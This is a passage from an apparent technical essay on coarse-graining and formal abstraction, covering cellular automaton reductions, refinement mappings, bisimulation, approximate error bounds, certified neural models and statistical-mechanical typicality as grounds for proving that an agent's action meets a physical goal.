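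### How often an exact coarse law exists

Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for such laws by choosing a block size N and running a rule for N steps on every arrangement of three adjacent blocks. They then chose a projection, which is c applied to a single block, and checked whether arrangements with the same projection always produced results with the same projection. If not, they tried another projection.

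They tried every two-valued projection up to N = 4, where 65,534 projections do not send all blocks to the same value. They also used a search that tries to discard as little as possible. It starts by merging just two block patterns, merges the two conflicting results whenever the check fails, and stops when the check passes. The result is useless if everything has merged into a single value by then.

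Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with 0 and 1 exchanged. They suspected that they had run out of computing power. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, used a search that abandons a partly specified projection as soon as it breaks the condition. On a laptop, they searched all coarse-grainings from one elementary rule to another with blocks of up to seven cells. They found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six, but the sixteen exceptions remained open.

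These coarse laws are less useful for proofs than the figure of 240 suggests, as rule 110 shows. Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced its 64 patterns for blocks of six cells to 63, and eliminated 1,131 of the 4,096 patterns for blocks of twelve. These reductions merge only patterns whose difference has no lasting effect, so the coarse rule is still as complex as the original.

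Israeli and Goldenfeld also reduced rule 110 to rule 0, under which every cell becomes 0 after one step. This works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, whatever the row before it. If c maps the block 01010 to 1 and every other block of five cells to 0, the coarse row is all zeros after one coarse step and stays that way. This proves that no block will read 01010 after the first coarse step, which is true for every starting row and so tells an agent nothing about the row it has. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the 2004 letter that first reported the search, presents the reduction as a case of predictable coarse dynamics, "however trivial". As Song and Grochow point out, a reduction to rule 0 always means that some pattern never occurs. Israeli and Goldenfeld's experiments suggest that almost all cellular automata have such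 a reduction if the blocks are large enough.

Israeli and Goldenfeld got a more useful result from a universal automaton with fourteen cell values, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. The design leaves part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with "keep the present value". Using blocks of two cells, they reduced the automaton to a four-value rule in which nothing ever changes. The coarse state records where three kinds of persistent structure are, so it supports predictions that depend on the starting row, even though the full system can run any program.

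Density, a familiar coarse variable in physics, worked less well. Rule 184 is a crude model of traffic in which a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. For blocks of two cells, the number of cars in each block is enough to predict the next coarse state. A block of ten has only eleven possible car counts, but the coarse laws that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for blocks of that size had 21 values, because some blocks with the same density behaved differently and had to be distinguished.

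### When a step has several outcomes

A model of a real process usually allows several outcomes from one state, because of noise, unknown contaminants or choices the agent has yet to make. The coarse law then gives a set of possible next macrostates, and a single equation no longer relates the two models. Computer scientists use several relations instead. In the table, the coarse model runs above the fine one, and G is a goal that holds in every microstate of the relevant macrostates.

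| Relation | Diagram in words | What it carries from coarse to fine |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Above every fine step x → x′ there is a coarse step c(x) → c(x′) | "never leaves a safe set" |
| Refinement mapping | Above every fine step there is a coarse step or no change, and every complete fine run meets the coarse model's requirements on progress | the above, and "eventually reaches G" |
| Bisimulation | Above every fine step there is a coarse step, and below every coarse step from c(x) there is a fine step from x | the above, and "can still reach G" |
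| Alternating simulation | For every coarse action there is a fine action whose outcomes all lie below outcomes of the coarse one | "the agent can force G" |
| Lumpability | From every x in a macrostate, the fine steps into a given next macrostate have the same total probability | the probability of reaching G by a given time |

*Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations* (Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath, 2012) describes simulation as the local counterpart of refinement. Refinement requires the coarse description to allow every whole behaviour of the fine system, while simulation compares the two one step at a time. If each step of a system has only one outcome, an exact coarse law for it is automatically a bisimulation.

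### Staying safe and making progress

Suppose a repair process on the toy crystal fills one vacancy or none in each hour. The coarse law sends a vacancy count of 3 to 2 or 3, a count of 2 to 1 or 2, and so on. Every fine step corresponds to a coarse step, so the coarse law simulates the fine dynamics. No coarse run that starts at 3 exceeds 3, so a crystal that starts with three vacancies never has more. By the bound from the previous section, at least 85 sites are then fully bonded at every step. The argument is by induction, since the crystal starts in the safe set and no step leads out of it.

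The same simulation can't prove that the crystal will ever be free of vacancies, because the coarse law allows the count to stay at 3 forever. A stricter law that takes the count from 3 to 2 to 1 to 0 without pausing wouldn't fix this, because the furnace could still lose power after the first hour. Every step that took place would match a coarse step, so the simulation would still hold, but the repair would never finish.

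A proof of "eventually reaches G" must therefore show that the fine system always has a next step until it reaches the goal, and that it does not keep moving forever inside one macrostate. The usual way to rule out endless motion is to find a non-negative integer that decreases with every fine step that leaves the macrostate unchanged. For an atom travelling straight towards a vacancy, this can be the number of sites left to cross. No such number exists if the atom wanders at random, because it can always step back, so one can at most prove that it arrives with some probability.

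Abadi and Lamport (1988), in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, which appeared in a journal in 1991, made these requirements precise for specifications of computer systems. A refinement mapping is a function from fine states to coarse states that meets four conditions:

1. It leaves the externally visible part of the state unchanged.
2. It sends every possible starting state to a possible starting state of the coarse model.
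3. It sends every fine step either to a coarse step or to no change.
4. It sends every complete behaviour of the fine system to one that meets the coarse model's supplementary requirements, which normally say what must eventually happen.

One can check the first three by looking at single states and single steps. The fourth concerns whole behaviours, but one can often prove it using a falling number of the kind just described. Abadi and Lamport show that if such a mapping exists, the coarse specification allows all of the fine system's observable behaviour.

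The converse fails, because a correct system may have no refinement mapping. Suppose the coarse specification describes a three-bit counter that shows only its last bit, while the actual device alternates between 0 and 1. Both produce the same visible behavior, but the device's state doesn't determine whether the counter is at 2 or 4. Abadi and Lamport solve this by adding to the fine model a *history variable* that records the past without affecting the system's behavior. A model of a physical material may need one too. For example, "this crystal has been annealed" is a natural coarse variable, but the present arrangement of the atoms may not show it.

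A mapping can also fail because the coarse model makes a choice before the device does. If the model picks ten random values before showing any of them, and the device picks each value only as it shows it, the mapping would depend on values the device hasn't picked yet. Abadi and Lamport add a *prophecy variable*, which stands for the future choices. They prove that history and prophecy variables together are always enough if the specifications meet three technical conditions. In *Prophecy Made Simple*, Lamport and Merz (2020) admit that the original prophecy variables were hard to use in practice, and offer a simpler kind. Manolios compares the branching possibilities of two systems instead of their individual runs, and proves that a mapping then always exists without Abadi and Lamport's conditions.

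### What is still possible

Simulation and refinement preserve statements about every run, but not necessarily statements that a suitable run exists, such as "It is still possible to repair this crystal." The coarse repair law allows the vacancy count to fall from 3 to 0, but the atoms in a particular crystal may be unable to reach one of its vacancies. Bisimulation excludes this case by requiring every crystal with three vacancies to have a step that leads to two. It also ensures that any counterexample in the coarse model corresponds to a violation the atoms can produce.

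This is a strong demand, and the best-known successes concern software. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, studied business processes in which several agents work on shared databases. The data values can come from an infinite set, and in general no algorithm can check claims about what the agents will come to know. If the number of distinct values in use at any moment is bounded, and the system treats values uniformly, there is a finite bisimilar model on which a program can check these claims.

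Robots are a harder case. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (Hofmann, 2023) describes a robot whose camera needs time to start up before the robot can grasp an object. If a planner records only the robot's location, it can't distinguish states where the robot can grasp immediately from states where it must first wait for the camera. Hofmann argues for including such details in the reasoning instead of leaving them to lower-level software. For noisy sensors and motors, he defines a bisimulation between a simple, non-probabilistic program and the detailed probabilistic program that carries it out.

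### Forcing an outcome

An agent chooses its actions, but it doesn't choose how the world responds. Suppose that heating a gas may produce diamond or soot. A coarse model that draws both as arrows from the same state does not say whether the agent or the gas picks the arrow, and a plan that simply follows the arrow to diamond is worthless if the gas picks. Alternating simulation keeps the two kinds of choice apart. For a microstate x in macrostate y, it requires that

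for every coarse action u there is a fine action v such that, for every fine outcome x′ of v, c(x′) is a coarse outcome of u.

The agent must be able to reproduce any action that the coarse plan might use, and the coarse model must allow for anything the atoms might do in response. Calbert, Girard and Jungers (2024), in *Characterizing simulation relations through control architectures in abstraction-based control*, credit the founding result to a 1998 paper by Rajeev Alur and colleagues. When both conditions hold, any controller that works on the coarse model has a counterpart that works on the fine one. The proof is a chain of inclusions. Every fine run lies below some coarse run, every coarse run meets the coarse goal, and every fine run below a run that meets the coarse goal meets the fine goal. The last inclusion requires rounding the coarse goal down, as with G♭, but for whole runs.

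The theorem guarantees that a fine controller exists, but that controller may need the microstate, which coarse-graining was meant to do without. In the toy crystal, suppose the coarse action is "fill one vacancy" and the fine actions are "place an atom at site s" for each of the hundred sites. Every arrangement with a vacancy has a suitable s, so the alternating simulation holds and the coarse plan removes all three vacancies in three steps. But an agent that can measure only the number of vacancies cannot tell which site to choose.

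Reissig, Weber and Rungger (*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, 2015) identified this problem and proved that the relation itself causes it, whatever method produces the controller. In their smallest example, two states of a machine share one coarse state. Input 1 moves the machine out of the first state, and input 0 moves it out of the second. The wrong input leaves the machine where it is, so no controller that receives only the coarse state can guarantee that the machine moves.

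Their *feedback refinement relation* also requires that the agent use the same physical action in both models, and that the coarse model cover that action's outcomes for every microstate in the macrostate. The agent can then read its instruments, look up the action in the coarse plan and take it. Reissig and colleagues proved that the relation is both necessary and sufficient for controllers of this simple form to work. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) applies the relation to safety. If the coarse controller keeps the macrostate in a safe set B, the same controller keeps the microstate in γ(B).

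For the toy crystal, this excludes "place an atom at the vacancy" and leaves actions such as "heat the whole crystal in carbon vapour", which the agent can take without knowing where the vacancies are. Their outcomes are less certain, so the coarse model has to allow for more possibilities. Calbert and colleagues warn that if nearby states drift apart, applying one action to a whole macrostate can spread its members so widely that no coarse plan succeeds. Better information about the exact state can make a plan workable again, but an agent can't get much of it for 10^23 atoms.

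### Secrecy and other properties of many runs

Refinement preserves any condition that each run satisfies or violates by itself, because the coarse description allows every run of the fine system. But refinement can break secrecy, which depends on the whole set of possible runs. For example, suppose a machine holds a secret bit and displays a bit. Its coarse description allows the display to show 0 or 1, whatever the secret is, so somebody who knows only the description learns nothing about the secret from the display. A machine that always displays the secret is a correct refinement, because the description allows each of its runs, but it reveals the secret.

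The machine removed possibilities that secrecy depended on. In *Hyperproperties* (2010), Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider call a condition on a whole set of runs a hyperproperty. Secrecy is one, and so is a limit on average response time. If a description allows responses after one second and after nine, with an average of five, an implementation may keep only the slow ones, raising the average to nine. Refinement is safe for a hyperproperty if every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable, which holds for "no run ever leaves the safe set" but not for secrecy or averages.

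A bisimulation preserves the set of coarse runs, so it also preserves secrecy against an observer who sees only the coarse variables. It does not guarantee secrecy against an observer who can also measure the machine's temperature or the exact timing of its display.

### Exact probabilities

The average response time in that example was undefined until we specified how often each run occurs. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) gives the condition under which coarse-graining preserves transition probabilities. A Markov chain is a random process whose next state depends only on its present one. It is *lumpable* if, within each macrostate, all microstates have the same total probability of moving into any given macrostate.

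Suppose that at each step one of the hundred sites of the toy crystal, picked at random, receives an atom if it is empty. With three vacancies, the chance that a step fills one is 3/100, wherever they are. Because the chance depends only on the number of vacancies, that number is itself a Markov chain, with 101 states instead of 2^100. Filling all three vacancies takes about 183 steps on average, and the chance that none remains after 500 steps is about 98%. If G is the condition that the crystal has no vacancies, this is the probability that the suggester needs for its claim about expected utility.

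Suppose instead that the randomly picked site loses its atom if it is next to a vacancy. Three vacancies in an L have seven filled neighbours, while three scattered ones have twelve, so the chance of going from three vacancies to four is between 7% and 12%, depending on the arrangement. The chain is therefore not lumpable, but the interval is still a sound description. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends alternating simulation in this way. The coarse model gives a range for each probability, and the true probabilities from every microstate must fall within it. A plan that succeeds often enough for all values in the ranges also succeeds often enough in the fine system.

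Chemistry has similar exact reductions. A protein with ten sites that can each carry a phosphate group has 1,024 forms, and a full model needs a concentration equation for each. If each site gains and loses its phosphate at a rate that doesn't depend on the other sites, ten equations are enough, one for the fraction of proteins with a phosphate at each site. *Internal coarse-graining of molecular systems* (Jérôme Feret, Vincent Danos and colleagues, 2009) automated this idea for networks in which the sites interact. The method uses the reaction rules, which usually mention only parts of molecules, to find fragments whose concentrations determine one another's rates of change.

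For a model of the early signals sent by the epidermal growth factor receptor, the method replaced 356 molecular species with 38 fragments. The reduced equations give the fragments' concentrations exactly for any reaction rates, but they cannot recover the concentration of every original species. They may therefore be insufficient to check a goal about one particular species. The original 356 equations were already coarse, since they describe concentrations in a well-mixed solution and leave out where the atoms are and how they move.

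## Approximate abstractions and safety margins

A small change to a system can make an exact coarse law fail. For example, a slight interaction between neighbouring phosphate sites makes the ten-equation model of a protein inexact. Most physical systems have only approximate coarse laws, so the two routes around the commuting square end in slightly different macrostates. A coarse proof can still establish the goal if we can bound the difference and the goal tolerates an error of that size.

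### Two models that stay close

Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, no longer required two models to agree. They asked only that the models stay within a fixed distance ε of each other, which assumes some way to measure distance between observations, such as the difference between two temperatures. Here the coarse-graining map c gives the observation of a microstate. A relation between microstates and macrostates is an *ε-approximate bisimulation* if every related pair (x, y) meets three conditions:

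1. c(x) and y are at most ε apart.
2. For every fine step x → x′ there is a coarse step y → y′ such that x′ and y′ are related.
3. For every coarse step y → y′ there is a fine step x → x′ such that x′ and y′ are related.

Every possible starting microstate also needs a related starting macrostate, and vice versa. With ε = 0, the relation is an ordinary bisimulation. Without the third condition, it is an approximate simulation, which is enough to prove that the fine system never enters an unsafe state.

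To avoid checking infinitely many pairs, Girard and Pappas use a *bisimulation function* V, which assigns a number to each pair. V(x, y) is at least the distance between c(x) and y. Whenever either model moves, the other can move so that V does not increase. If V starts at or below ε, these matching moves keep both V and the distance at or below ε. Engineers prove that machines are stable in much the same way, using a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that never rises while the machine runs.

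For example, suppose the gap between a furnace's temperature and its set point shrinks each minute to 0.9 of its previous size, except that draughts can change the result by up to 0.01 degrees. The coarse law ignores the draughts and multiplies the gap by 0.9. If its prediction is wrong by e degrees now, it will be wrong by at most 0.9e + 0.01 a minute later. Let V be the larger of e and 0.1. If e is at most 0.1, the next error is at most 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.1. If e is above 0.1, the next error is smaller than e. So V never rises, and a prediction that starts correct stays within 0.1 degrees of the true gap.

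Tolerances add up along a chain of models. Girard and Pappas prove that if a first model approximates the fine system to within ε₁, and a second approximates the first to within ε₂, then the second approximates the fine system to within ε₁ + ε₂.

### Shrinking the goal

Let B be a set of macrostates contained in G♭, so that every microstate whose macrostate is in B satisfies G. Remove a border of width ε from B:

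B₋ε = {y : every macrostate within ε of y is in B}.

A proof of the atomic goal then takes three steps:

1. Prove that every run of the coarse model ends in B₋ε.
2. By the approximate simulation, the actual final macrostate is within ε of the end of some coarse run.
3. The actual macrostate is therefore in B, so the atoms satisfy G.

In the diamond lattice, a vacancy fraction of at most 0.002 guarantees that 99% of the atoms have four carbon neighbours. If a coarse model of crystal growth predicts the vacancy fraction to within 0.0005, the proof has to show that the predicted fraction is at most 0.0015. The lattice condition is unchanged and still needs its own proof.

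If the coarse model fails the smaller goal, the original goal may still hold. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the usual response, which is to refine the abstraction to reduce its error and try again.

A predicate with a sharp threshold needs a margin because when a prediction is close to the threshold, the true value could be on either side. If the model's error is at most ε = 0.0005 and it predicts a vacancy fraction of 0.0019, the true value may be anywhere from 0.0014 to 0.0024. A better model narrows the range of predictions that leave the answer undecided, but some remain as long as ε is above zero. An agent that needs a proof should therefore aim for a value well inside the threshold.

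Some goals become empty when they are shrunk to allow for prediction error. Suppose the goal is that a region contains an even number of atoms, and the predicted number may be wrong by one. Every even number is next to an odd one, so the smaller goal is empty and the coarse model can't prove that the original goal is met. The goal of having no vacancies has the same problem if the count may be wrong by one. The definition of a bond in G tolerates much more error, since a calculated distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond would have to be wrong by 0.36 ångströms before a bond disappeared.

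Girard and Pappas show how a safety margin limits simplification in a system of 100 variables that must never enter an unsafe region. Disturbances grow in six directions and die out in the other 94. A model that kept only the six growing directions had too large a tolerance to prove safety, although the system was safe. Adding the four directions in which disturbances die out most slowly was enough to prove it. Checking safety with the ten-variable model took about 4 seconds, including calculating its tolerance, compared with 51 seconds for the full system. Girard and Pappas note that the six-variable model might have been enough if the system had stayed farther from the unsafe region.

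### When errors die out and when they grow

Suppose each step adds an error of at most η and multiplies the existing error by k. Starting from a correct prediction, the error after t steps is at most

η(1 + k + k² + … + k^(t−1)) = η(1 − k^t)/(1 − k), if k is not 1.

For the furnace, η is 0.01 and k is 0.9. The bound is 0.065 degrees after ten minutes and 0.0995 after fifty, and never reaches 0.1. If k were 1, the errors would simply add up, reaching 0.1 after ten steps and 10 after a thousand. If k were 2, the bound would pass 1 at the seventh step.

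*Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) restates a standard theorem that if the difference between any two runs of a system dies out, the system has an approximate bisimulation for every tolerance ε above zero, given a fine enough grid of coarse states. The paper also studies a system in which differences grow because a number x doubles at every step. If x stays between 1 and 16, it can double only a few times, and 16 coarse states are enough for a tolerance of 1. If x can grow without limit, no fixed tolerance works for a model that groups different numbers together, because the difference between any two numbers in a group eventually exceeds the tolerance.

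A relative tolerance does work. The coarse state can record which two successive powers of two x lies between, and each doubling moves x to the next interval. The difference between x and the interval's midpoint is always at most a third of the midpoint. This approximation is useful for a goal about the rough size of x, but not for one about its last digit.

The atoms in a fluid behave more like the doubling system than the furnace. A small error e₀ in their positions and velocities typically grows as e₀e^(λt), where λ is the largest *Lyapunov exponent*, so it reaches order one at about

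t = ln(1/e₀)/λ.

For a relative error of 10^-10, the logarithm is 23, so if λ is one per picosecond (10^-12 seconds), the prediction fails after about 23 picoseconds.

Molecular simulations suggest that errors in dense matter grow faster than this. *FlashMD* (2025) introduces a neural network that predicts atomic motion over long time steps, and compares its exponents with those of ordinary molecular dynamics. In the ordinary simulations at 300 kelvin, 1/λ was 137 femtoseconds for liquid water and 294 femtoseconds for a disordered solid of germanium and tellurium. λ was therefore about 7.3 and 3.4 per picosecond, and an error of 10^-10 reaches order one in about 3.2 picoseconds in the water and 6.8 picoseconds in the solid.

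In air, by contrast, the exponent is only a few hundredths per picosecond, based on the earlier estimate of sixteen digits lost in a nanosecond or two. The exponent can also change as a material cools. *The End of Chaos at the Ideal Glass Transition* (2026) studies it in simulated glass-forming liquids. An exponent of zero would mean that small errors no longer grow exponentially.

More precise starting data barely extends the forecast. In water, each extra correct digit adds about 0.3 picoseconds, so forecasting one second would take about three trillion digits for each number. For this reason, *FlashMD* calls the error in a single trajectory "nearly meaningless" and treats collective behaviour as what matters.

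An approximate bisimulation does not require the atomic trajectories to match either, because its first condition compares only c(x) with y. As with rule 146, fine errors can spread without affecting the coarse history, so we can't infer from the atoms' λ how quickly a coarse prediction goes wrong. We have to find η and k for the coarse variables directly.

### Errors in a probability

If the process is random, we may need to bound the error in the probability of satisfying G. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) notes that the conditions for exact lumping are well known, but that few researchers have studied formal error bounds when exact lumping is impossible.

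One approach allows an error ε in the transition probabilities. In the version that *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) uses, two related states must agree on basic facts such as whether the goal holds. For any set of states A, the chance that one of them moves into A may exceed the chance that the other moves to a state related to a member of A by at most ε. It is then possible to run the two chains side by side so that matched states stay matched with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. After n steps they are still matched with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, so the two probabilities of reaching G by then differ by at most

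1 − (1 − ε)^n,

which is close to nε while nε is small. *Sound approximate and asymptotic probabilistic bisimulations for PCTL* (2021) makes the number of steps part of the definition, so that two states can be similar for n steps but not for longer.

In the toy crystal where each step fills a randomly chosen site, the probability that all three vacancies are gone after 500 steps is 98%. If ε is 0.001, the bound is 39 percentage points, so the guaranteed probability is only 59%. To reduce the bound to half a percentage point, ε has to be about 0.00001.

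*Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) derives a similar bound for processes in continuous time. If the two models differ only in their transition probabilities, the bound is 1 − e^(−qtε), where t is the time and q the number of steps per unit time. The bound is exact for some pairs of models, so it can't be improved without further information. It approaches one as t grows, although the actual difference is usually much smaller.

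In the crystal example, the general bound is more pessimistic because it has to allow a 0.1% chance at every step of falling into a state from which repair is impossible. Suppose instead that the only uncertainty is in the chances of filling a vacancy, which are 3%, 2% and 1% as the vacancies disappear, and that each may be off by up to 0.1 percentage points. In the worst case they are 2.9%, 1.9% and 0.9%, and the repair still finishes within 500 steps with probability 97%.

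A coarse model with a range for each probability can use this extra knowledge, which is lost if we subtract one total error at the end. *Efficiency through Uncertainty* (2019) builds such models for random systems with linear dynamics. Its method works over unlimited time and can handle more than ten continuous variables. A simpler lower bound in *Robust Dynamic Programming for Temporal Logic Control of Stochastic Systems* (2018) falls to zero as the time horizon grows, so it cannot support a claim about unlimited time.

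For continuous variables, a common method divides the range into small cells and uses one point to represent each cell. The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) gives a bound on the resulting error in the probability of meeting the goal:

error ≤ T × δ × H × L.

T is the number of steps, δ the cell size and L the volume of the whole range. H is an upper bound on how quickly the probability density of the next state changes as the present state changes. Replacing a state with its cell's representative point changes that density by at most δH, and integrating over the whole range gives a total change of at most δHL per step.

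The survey's running example is a heated room. With the heater off, each step keeps 60% of the present temperature, adds a constant for the weather outside, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 degrees. This makes H about 0.4. For a ten-degree range and 100 steps, cells a thousandth of a degree wide give an error bound of 0.4, which is too large to be useful. A bound of 0.01 requires about 400,000 cells for this single variable. The bound gets worse as the noise gets weaker, because the next state then depends more sharply on the present one, and a tenth of the noise makes H a hundred times larger.

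A different calculation in *Quantitative Approximation of the Probability Distribution of a Markov Process* (2015) tracks the error in the density itself. As with the furnace, each step multiplies the old error by a constant and adds some new error. But this constant can exceed one even when the physical motion contracts, because squeezing a distribution makes its density taller, which magnifies any error in the density.

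A model can have both kinds of error. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − δ (here a probability, not a cell size), the coarse and fine runs stay within ε of each other for the whole period. Then

P(the fine run meets the goal) ≥ P(the coarse run meets the goal shrunk by ε) − δ.

The suggester's target theorem needs a margin too. If the coarse model gives the probabilities for the action and the fallback each to within δ, the action's probability in the coarse model has to exceed the fallback's by at least 2δ.

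### Learned and certified abstractions

Recent methods often train a neural network to approximate the fine model and then prove a bound on the error. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) proves that a network N differs from the true law f by at most ε at every point of a bounded region. It then treats the difference as an unknown disturbance of size at most ε. Every run of the real system is also a run of the disturbed network, so a safety proof for the disturbed network also holds for the real system.

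To prove the bound, the method cuts the region into boxes and replaces f in each box with a linear function whose maximum error is known. A program then searches each box for a point where N might differ from f by more than ε. If it finds one but N is actually within ε of f there, the method splits the box and searches again.

The table gives some results from Mathiesen and colleagues and from Coppola and colleagues. Each error is in its system's own units. An error in a rate of change or in a single step can grow over time, while a bound on the error over whole runs already includes that growth.

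| Source and system | Variables | ε | What ε bounds | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathiesen and colleagues, water tank | 1 | 0.007 | rate of change | 0.6 seconds |
| Same, Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | rate of change | 49 seconds |
| Same, network trained on the chaotic Lorenz system | 3 | 0.6 | one step | 89 hours |
| Coppola and colleagues, linear system, 152 coarse states | 2 | 0.3 | whole runs | 10 seconds |
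| Same, 1,431 coarse states | 2 | 0.1 | whole runs | 93 seconds |

The largest system Mathiesen and colleagues certified was a spacecraft model with seven variables. In the Lorenz case, the fine model was itself a neural network with 4.2 million parameters, and the coarse model was a network with about 67,000.

Another of their networks predicted fifty steps of a two-variable system. Its mean squared error on test data was only 0.002, but the search found two starting points, near a corner of the region, from which some predictions were wrong by more than 0.1. They proved that the error stayed within 0.1 for 99.03% of the region. The low average error did not rule out larger errors at particular points, so a proof that relies on the 0.1 bound can cover only the starting points in the certified part of the region.

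Other methods learn the coarse variables as well as the law. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) uses a trained encoder as the coarse-graining map c. The method guarantees that when the coarse model has reached its goal, the real system has reached its own goal with probability at least 1 − δ.

Zhang and Soudjani (2026), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, estimate the transition probabilities from observations without assuming a form for the law or the noise. With n observations of a system with d variables, the error eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(3+d)). At that rate, making the error ten times smaller takes 100,000 times as much data for two variables and 10^13 times as much for ten.

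These methods certify a simpler model against equations for, or measurements of, a modest number of variables. None of them can start from the atoms of a visible crystal. For a diamond reactor, they might prove that a simple control model stays within ε of the equations for temperature and gas flow. The error between those equations and the behavior of the atoms needs a separate bound, which must be added to ε before shrinking the goal.

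## Guarantees that hold for most microstates but not all

We can't prove an error bound that holds for every microstate, even for air in a sealed box. Some arrangements of the molecules will lead all the air to collect in one half of the box within a second, and a pressure gauge can't rule them out. These arrangements are so rare that nobody has ever seen one, which is why physicists make claims about nearly all microstates rather than all. To use such a claim in a proof, we have to specify how to measure "nearly all" and explain why the actual microstate should not be an exception.

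### Macrostates as regions of phase space

The positions and momenta of N particles make up 6N numbers, so each microstate is a point in a 6N-dimensional space called *phase space*. The set γ(y) of microstates that share a macrostate y is a region of that space. An isolated system keeps its total energy constant, so its point stays in a thin layer of phase space called the *energy shell*.

Ludwig Boltzmann compared the sizes of these regions in the 1870s. *Microscopic Origins of Macroscopic Behavior* (Lebowitz, 2021) divides the box into cells, far fewer than there are particles, and defines a macrostate by the number of particles, the momentum and the energy in each cell, to within some tolerance. One region, called the *equilibrium* macrostate, usually fills almost the whole shell. For a gas, this is the region in which the particles are spread evenly through the box. Boltzmann's entropy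 of a macrostate is k log |γ(y)|, where |γ(y)| is the region's volume and k is a constant, so equilibrium has the highest entropy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) notes exceptions in which the other regions together are larger than the equilibrium one.

A cruder macrostate, the number of particles in the left half of the box, shows why one region is much larger than the rest. If the particles are independent and each is equally likely to be in either half, the chance that all N are on the left is 2^-N.

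| Particles | Chance that all are on the left | Chance that 49% to 51% are on the left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1 in 1,000 | 25% |
| 100 | 8 × 10^-31 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10^-3011 | 96% |
| 10^22 | about 10^(−3 × 10^21) | short of 100% by less than 10^(−8 × 10^17) |

If someone had checked 100 particles a billion times a second since the Big Bang, and the checks were independent, the chance of ever finding them all on the left would be about one in three thousand. The last row describes about 0.4 litres of ordinary air. The chance of finding all of that air on the left has about 3 × 10^21 zeros after the decimal point.

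Most microstates are close to the even split because density, like most macroscopic variables, sums contributions from a great many particles, and the deviations largely cancel. Baldovin, Gradenigo and colleagues (2024), in *On the foundations of statistical mechanics*, attribute the simplicity of macroscopic laws to this averaging.

### Why worst-case proofs fail

Suppose a partition holding a gas in the left half of a box is removed, and after a time τ the gas looks evenly spread. If the velocity of every molecule is then reversed, the molecules retrace their paths, because Newton's laws are time-reversible, and after another τ they are all back in the left half. At the moment of reversal, the gas has the same density, temperature and pressure throughout as it would at equilibrium, so the reversed microstate belongs to γ(y), where y is the equilibrium macrostate.

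A sound coarse law must allow for every microstate in γ(y), so it must include a step from "evenly spread" to "all on the left". The same construction gives a path from equilibrium to any other state from which the gas can relax to equilibrium, such as one with all the heat in a corner. With these paths allowed, almost the only guarantees that can be proved are conservation laws, for example that the number of carbon atoms in the box will stay the same.

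In a diamond reactor, some arrangements of the gas would make every carbon-bearing molecule miss the seed crystal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's strict rule requires a proof that the action implies the goal, so an agent following it could never run the reactor, even with perfect seals and pure methane. Counterexample-guided refinement doesn't help, because the agent can't rule out these arrangements by measurement.

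We can work out how rare the exceptions are without following any molecules. By Liouville's theorem, a set of points in phase space keeps the same volume as it moves under the laws of mechanics. So the microstates whose molecules will all be on the left at a time t from now fill the same volume as those whose molecules are all on the left now, which is a share 2^-N of the shell. If we choose a billion moments, the share of microstates whose molecules will all be on the left at one or more of them is at most 10^9 × 2^-N.

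The provable claim therefore has a different form. Let μ be a probability measure on microstates, such as one proportional to volume, and let E be the set of microstates in γ(y) for which a prediction fails. The claim is that

μ(E) ≤ δ μ(γ(y)),

or in words, that the prediction holds with probability at least 1 − δ under μ, given the macrostate y. Behaviour that meets this condition for a very small δ is *typical*. Werndl (2013), in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems*, separates this definition from a stricter one in which the exceptions have measure zero. A finite gas meets only the looser definition here, because 2^-N is tiny but not zero. An agent that maximises expected utility can use such a claim by counting δ as a chance of failure.

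### Loschmidt's objection and the typicality reply

Josef Loschmidt published the reversal argument in 1876 as an objection to Boltzmann, who was trying to derive the law of increasing entropy from mechanics. If every motion can run backwards, mechanics alone cannot imply that entropy always rises. Twenty years later, Ernst Zermelo added that an isolated system in a finite box must eventually return close to almost any state it starts from, including low-entropy ones.

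Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, answers that both arguments prove only that badly behaved microstates exist. Boltzmann came to accept that they do, but claimed that by far most of the microstates in each macrostate behave properly. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of a thousand ones has a nonzero probability, and concludes that his dice must be loaded because he has never seen such a run. Lebowitz notes that within any macrostate, the share of microstates whose entropy noticeably falls shrinks exponentially as the number of atoms grows.

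The exceptions to such a guarantee must be rare within the starting macrostate, and Liouville's theorem alone does not show that they are. A gas of N particles that starts in the left half of its container occupies only a share 2^-N of the energy shell, so a theorem that holds for all but 2^-N of the shell could fail for every microstate in which the gas might start. Lebowitz considers the argument from phase-space volumes the correct explanation of why the exceptions are rare, but he also calls it "very far from a mathematical theorem" and notes that it gives no time scales.

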